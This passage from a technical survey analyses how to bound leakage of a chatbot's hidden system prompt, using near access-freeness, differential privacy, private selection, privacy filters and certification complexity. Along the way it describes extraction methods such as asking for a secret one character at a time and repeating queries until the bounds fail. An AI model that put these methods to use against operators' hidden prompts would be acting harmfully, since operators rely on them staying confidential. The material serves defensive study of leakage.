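The running example's 4.5% risk per query depends on an assumed miss rate. An operator can measure the miss rate on known attacks, but a new attack may get past the detector more often. A proof has to limit leakage for every query, including ones nobody has tried. Researchers have proved such limits for procedures that closely resemble regeneration, but most of the proofs concern copyrighted works or personal records and apply only partly to a hidden prompt.

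### Near access-freeness

Under copyright law, someone who has never had access to a poem doesn't infringe its copyright by writing the same lines. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) base a mathematical guarantee on this idea in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They compare the full model with a "safe" model whose training data didn't include the protected work. The safe model could still produce the work by accident, but this is very unlikely for a long text. If the full model is never much more likely than the safe one to give any particular answer, its chance of copying the work must also be small.

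Let p(y | x) be the probability that the full model answers prompt x with y, and let s(y | x) be the same probability for the safe model. The full model is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work, prompt and answer,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · s(y | x).

With k = 0 the two models must behave identically, and each further bit of k doubles the permitted difference.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would cost too much, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half and train one model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. Their algorithm, CP-k (for "copy protection"), then works as follows:

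1. The full model writes a draft y.
2. The program computes log₂(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) for each half-model q.
3. If neither value exceeds k, the program releases the draft.
4. Otherwise, it discards the draft and has the full model write another from the same prompt.

CP-k is a form of resampling whose detector needs no copy of the protected text. It flags a draft if the full model assigns it a much higher probability than a half-model does, as happens when the full model reproduces text that was missing from the half-model's training data. PromptKeeper's detector also relies on probability, but it can mistake a stock phrase for a leak. CP-k doesn't flag stock phrases, because all the models assign them a high probability.

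The guarantee follows in two steps. An acceptable draft is at most 2ᵏ times as likely under the full model as under the safe one. If the test accepts a share a of all drafts, discarding the rest makes each acceptable draft 1/a times as likely as before. So for any set F of forbidden answers,

Pr[CP-k gives an answer in F] ≤ (2ᵏ / a) · Pr[the safe model gives an answer in F].

Vyas and colleagues tried the algorithm on an image generator. They added many copies of two images to a standard training set, so that the copies made up about 2% of it, and the unprotected model reproduced both images. With k = 500, the test accepted 96.5% of drafts, and none of 2,000 released images copied either one. By their rough estimate, a safe model would produce one exact image with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the bound on an exact copy would be below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

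### Applying the bound to a hidden prompt

An operator could use the same test to protect a system prompt by running the model with a dummy prompt as the safe model. This would need no retraining, and the safe model would only have to compute how likely the finished draft was, which is much faster than writing one. Vyas and colleagues don't propose this, but their derivation doesn't depend on whether the secret comes from training data or from a prompt.

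If k = 10 and the acceptance rate is 0.5, the bound allows a forbidden answer to be up to 2¹⁰ / 0.5 = 2,048 times as likely as it would be without the secret.

This protects a random 16-character code very well. There are about 4.8 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so a model that had never received the code would guess it with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Multiplying by 2,048 gives about 4 × 10⁻²⁶. Even if an answer contained a thousand guesses, the chance that one was right would stay below 10⁻²².

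The bound guarantees nothing for the word limit. If a model without the prompt is equally likely to name any of the 181 possible limits, it has a 1 in 181 chance of naming the right one, and the bound is 2,048 / 181, or about 11. No probability can exceed 1, so even an assistant that revealed the limit every time would satisfy the bound.

A smaller k would lower the bound, but ordinary emails would exceed it because the ratio builds up over the whole answer. To bring the bound for the word limit down to 5% at the same acceptance rate, the operator would need a k of about 2.2. If each of an email's 90 tokens were 8% more likely with the real prompt than with the dummy, the total ratio would be about 1,000, or 10 bits. At k = 2.2, the average difference per token could be no more than 1.7%, which is smaller than the differences operators want their system prompts to make.

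The acceptance rate also depends on the query, which the attacker chooses. If a query made every draft contain the access code, any draft that passed the test would leak it. But fewer than one draft in 10²⁵ could pass, so in practice the algorithm would never finish. This is safer than the unlimited resampling described earlier, which released a leak after 20 drafts on average, but it could waste an enormous amount of computing power.

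If the operator caps the number of drafts, it no longer has to estimate the acceptance rate for every query. Each draft releases a forbidden answer with a probability of at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's, so if the application abstains after three rejected drafts, 3 can replace 1/a in the bound. At k = 10, the factor is then 3,072 whatever the acceptance rate. However, the abstentions may themselves reveal something.

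### How the guarantee weakens over many queries

Repeating the same attack hardly weakens the protection of the whole access code. After a billion queries, each at k = 10 and an acceptance rate of 0.5, the bound would still be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Asking for the code one character at a time is far more effective. A model without the code would guess a given character correctly 1 time in 62. Multiplying that probability by 2,048 gives a bound of about 33, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound allows the application to give the right character every time and reveal the whole code in sixteen answers.

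Adding up the bits leads to the same problem. Each answer can carry up to 11 bits (10 from k and one from the acceptance rate), and the code holds about 95. After eight answers, the attacker's chance of knowing the code is still at most 0.6%. With the ninth, the total passes 95 bits and the bound no longer limits that chance.

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves this by constructing, for any k above zero, however small, a model that meets the definition on every prompt and still lets a user recover all its training data. The safe model it is compared with outputs random bits. If k is at least 1, the constructed model can return a few bits of the data in each answer, since the safe model is fairly likely to produce any short string of bits by chance.

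If k is below 1, the model answers a request for a bit of the data with a coin flip slightly biased toward the true value. At k = 0.1, its answer matches the true bit 53.6% of the time. A user who asks for the same bit about 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. The definition allows such a model, though nobody would build one for ordinary use, so meeting the definition can't be enough to keep a secret from someone who asks many times.

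Cohen also shows that a single prompt can defeat a related algorithm by Vyas and colleagues, which doesn't resample. For each possible answer, the algorithm takes the smaller of the two half-models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the training procedure also stores a table that links a description of each book's ideas to its text. Given the description, the half-model that has the book always returns its text. The other half-model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The book's text is then the only one to which both give a probability above zero, so rescaling raises its probability to 1.

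The proved bound still holds here, because the permitted k varies with the prompt and is enormous for this one. Adapting the construction to CP-k can leave the algorithm resampling forever. An operator who wants protection therefore has to know that k is low enough and the acceptance rate high enough for the attacker's prompts as well as for typical ones.

Cohen considers the VA3 attack on image generators good evidence of weaknesses in CP-k, but points out that the attacked version fixed the share of accepted images rather than k, so the published guarantee doesn't apply directly to that version.

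Other critics object to the legal reasoning. Cohen quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that it's no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and concludes that near access-freeness can protect only by making close copies rare.

Vyas and colleagues say that a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright but could seriously violate someone's privacy. For a hidden prompt, the size of the secret matters more than the law. The word limit contains only 7.5 bits, so a leak of a few bits could reveal much of it, as it could with a medical diagnosis but not with a novel.

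### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Awan and Rao used to measure what delays reveal, is a stricter standard. A procedure M meets it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and if several procedures use the same data, their values of ε add up. When a model is trained in this way, the guarantee applies to the model itself, and so to every answer it later gives. Near access-freeness covers only individual answers, and a model could meet it even if its weights stored the entire training set.

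Cohen uses this difference to propose a replacement for near access-freeness. The new guarantee protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. Cohen proves that differentially private training provides this guarantee, but only if at most one item in the training data derives from any given copyrighted work, counting parodies and other derivatives as well as copies. Cohen calls meeting this condition hopeless for the training data of a large general model, and feasible but expensive for a collection of tens of thousands of items.

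Differential privacy is a poor fit for a system prompt because the prompt is supposed to change the answers. Suppose a prompt sets a word limit for emails, and the assistant's answers satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 for any two limits. An attacker who started with 181 equally likely limits could be at most 1.5% sure of the right one after one answer. But the assistant could hardly obey the limit, since a 300-word email could be at most 2.7 times as likely under a limit of 400 as under a limit of 100. The protection also weakens quickly with more answers, and the attacker could be up to 45% sure after five and up to 99% sure after ten.

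### Repeating a private procedure until the result is good enough

A differentially private program adds random noise to its results, so some are poor. One remedy is to run the program again until a result passes a test, as an application does when it resamples. Liu and Talwar worked out how much privacy is lost this way in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018), and Papernot and Steinke improved one of their results in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021). The total privacy loss depends on the rule for stopping, as the table shows for a program with a privacy loss of ε per run.

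| Stopping rule | Total privacy cost |
|---|---|
| Run it m times and keep the best result | mε |
| Stop at the first result that passes a fixed test | 2ε |
| After each run, stop with a fixed probability, then keep the best result so far | 3ε |
| Draw the number of runs from a logarithmic distribution, then keep the best result | 2ε |

If a program repeats until it passes a fixed test, the probability that it ends with a particular result is the probability that one run gives that result, divided by the probability that one run passes. Changing one person's record can raise the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε and lower the second by at most the same factor. The ratio therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε), however many runs it takes, which gives the privacy bound of 2ε.

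A fixed number of runs weakens privacy more because the best of several results is poor only if all of them are. Suppose a single run gives a poor result 50% of the time with one database and 55% of the time with a neighbouring one. The best of ten runs is poor about 0.10% of the time with the first database and 0.25% with the second. The ratio between the two probabilities has grown from 1.1 to 2.6, so a poor result is much stronger evidence of which database the program used.

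If the program instead has a 10% chance of stopping after each run, it still makes ten runs on average, but the figures become 9.1% and 10.9%. Their ratio is only 1.2, because a poor result may mean that the program stopped early. Privacy improves but quality falls, since poor results are now far more common.

The theorem doesn't apply to resampling until a draft passes a detector, although this procedure resembles the second row of the table. The theorem requires each run, including the score that decides whether the result passes, to be differentially private before any repetition. A draft written with the real prompt doesn't meet that condition, and neither does the score of a detector that compares the draft with the secret. The program must also hide the number of runs, which Awan and Rao showed can reveal private data by itself.

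### When should a session end?

A privacy filter is a program that decides after each answer whether a session may continue. One natural design measures how much the earlier answers actually revealed and ends the session before the total exceeds a budget. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows how such a filter can fail.

In one counterexample, each request returns the whole database with a small probability p and a blank otherwise. A blank is equally likely whatever the database contains, so it reveals nothing about the contents. After 50 blanks, the measured loss is still zero, but the next request is as likely to return the whole database as the first was.

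Suppose the filter uses no randomness and decides only from the past loss and the rules for the present and future releases. This information stays the same after every blank, so the filter must make the same decision each time. If it refuses the first request, it allows nothing. Otherwise, it allows the same request repeatedly until the database is released.

Counting the requests prevents this. A limit of t requests keeps the risk within δ if

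(1 − p)ᵗ ≥ 1 − δ.

With p = 0.02% and δ = 1%, the filter can allow 50 requests. Randomness can also help. If a single request had a 2% chance of revealing the database and the permitted risk was 1%, a filter without randomness would have to refuse it, but one that allowed it half the time would stay within the limit.

The past loss can still be useful when early losses are small. Taylor and colleagues describe another process in which most answers reveal nothing and about one in a thousand reveals a small amount that fits within the budget. A filter that measures the actual loss can stop after the first answer that reveals anything. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it allows at least 415 answers on average, if the average excludes a tiny share of unusually long sessions. A filter that doesn't use the answers can allow at most 1.54 on average.

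A chatbot's leaks can be of either kind. One answer might reveal only that the assistant writes business emails, while another gives away the whole access code. Ending the session after the first confirmed disclosure would work in the first case but come too late in the second. The three-flag limit described earlier is safer because it also counts attempts that leak nothing. Guarding against attacks that never trigger the detector would still require a limit on all queries.

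### Finding a leak and certifying its absence

The formula for t assumes that someone knows p. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) examines how hard it is to establish such a limit. It considers a fixed set of permitted prompts, a model with fixed settings, and a judge that decides whether an answer contains a leak. A *witness* is a prompt together with the random draws that made the model leak. Anyone with the model can check a witness by running it again with the same draws. A *certificate* has to establish that no permitted prompt makes the model leak with a probability above a chosen limit.

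Feng and Stiller prove that, for models in general, deciding whether any leak exists is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed leak quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Certifying that no leak exists is co-NP-complete when the model doesn't sample at random. A single leak disproves the claim, but if the claim is true, it may have no short proof. Random sampling makes exact certification harder still, because calculating the leak probability of even one prompt can require counting over all possible draws.

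These are worst-case results, so a particular chatbot might be easier to certify. Feng and Stiller found a fast way to certify some very simple networks that use attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. In these networks, only the last layer combines information from the whole prompt. Certification is co-NP-complete for some networks with two such layers, and large language models typically have dozens.

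A witness doesn't necessarily contradict a certificate. If an operator promises a leak probability below 1%, one leak in 10,000 runs of a prompt is compatible with that promise. The operator can test the promise for a single prompt by running it repeatedly. After 299 clean answers in a row, they can be 95% confident that the prompt leaks less than 1% of the time. This result doesn't extend to other prompts.

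Feng and Stiller also measured how often a limited audit fails. They planted secrets in models and ran a complete set of 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model version, at least one prompt produced a leak. An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of these combinations. If only one prompt leaked, the auditor would miss it 94% of the time.

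Even a complete audit may not apply to the finished product. When the researchers ran the prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict changed for one of the 48 combinations with specially trained models.

### What an ordinary chatbot would need

Suppose that an operator rents a model from another company, gives it a hidden prompt and lets users type whatever they like.

| Guarantee | Main requirements | Does this chatbot meet them? |
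|---|---|---|
| CP-k's ratio test | Token probabilities with and without the secret; a secret that is hard to guess; few answers per attacker | Sometimes, for a long random code |
| Private selection | Drafts and scores that hardly depend on the secret; a hidden number of attempts | No |
| A capped number of queries | A proven limit on each answer's leak probability; one count across all of an attacker's accounts | No |
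| A certificate for every prompt | A fixed model and settings; a manageable set of prompts; a judge that recognises every leak | No |

A certificate is especially hard to obtain when users can type anything. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word messages, and each further turn of a conversation multiplies that number. If users could only choose from a menu of 50 questions, the operator could test each one thousands of times. The operator would also have to start again if the company that owns the model updated it.

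An ordinary chatbot can meet narrower guarantees that follow from how the operator builds it, such as BloomScrub's certificate against long verbatim quotes.

Another guarantee comes from the fixed treatment of sensitive subjects described earlier, in which the application sends every question about word limits to the dummy prompt. Under near access-freeness, each of these answers has k = 0, so the total stays at zero no matter how many times the attacker asks or how many accounts they use. The guarantee doesn't cover questions that the application still answers with the real prompt.
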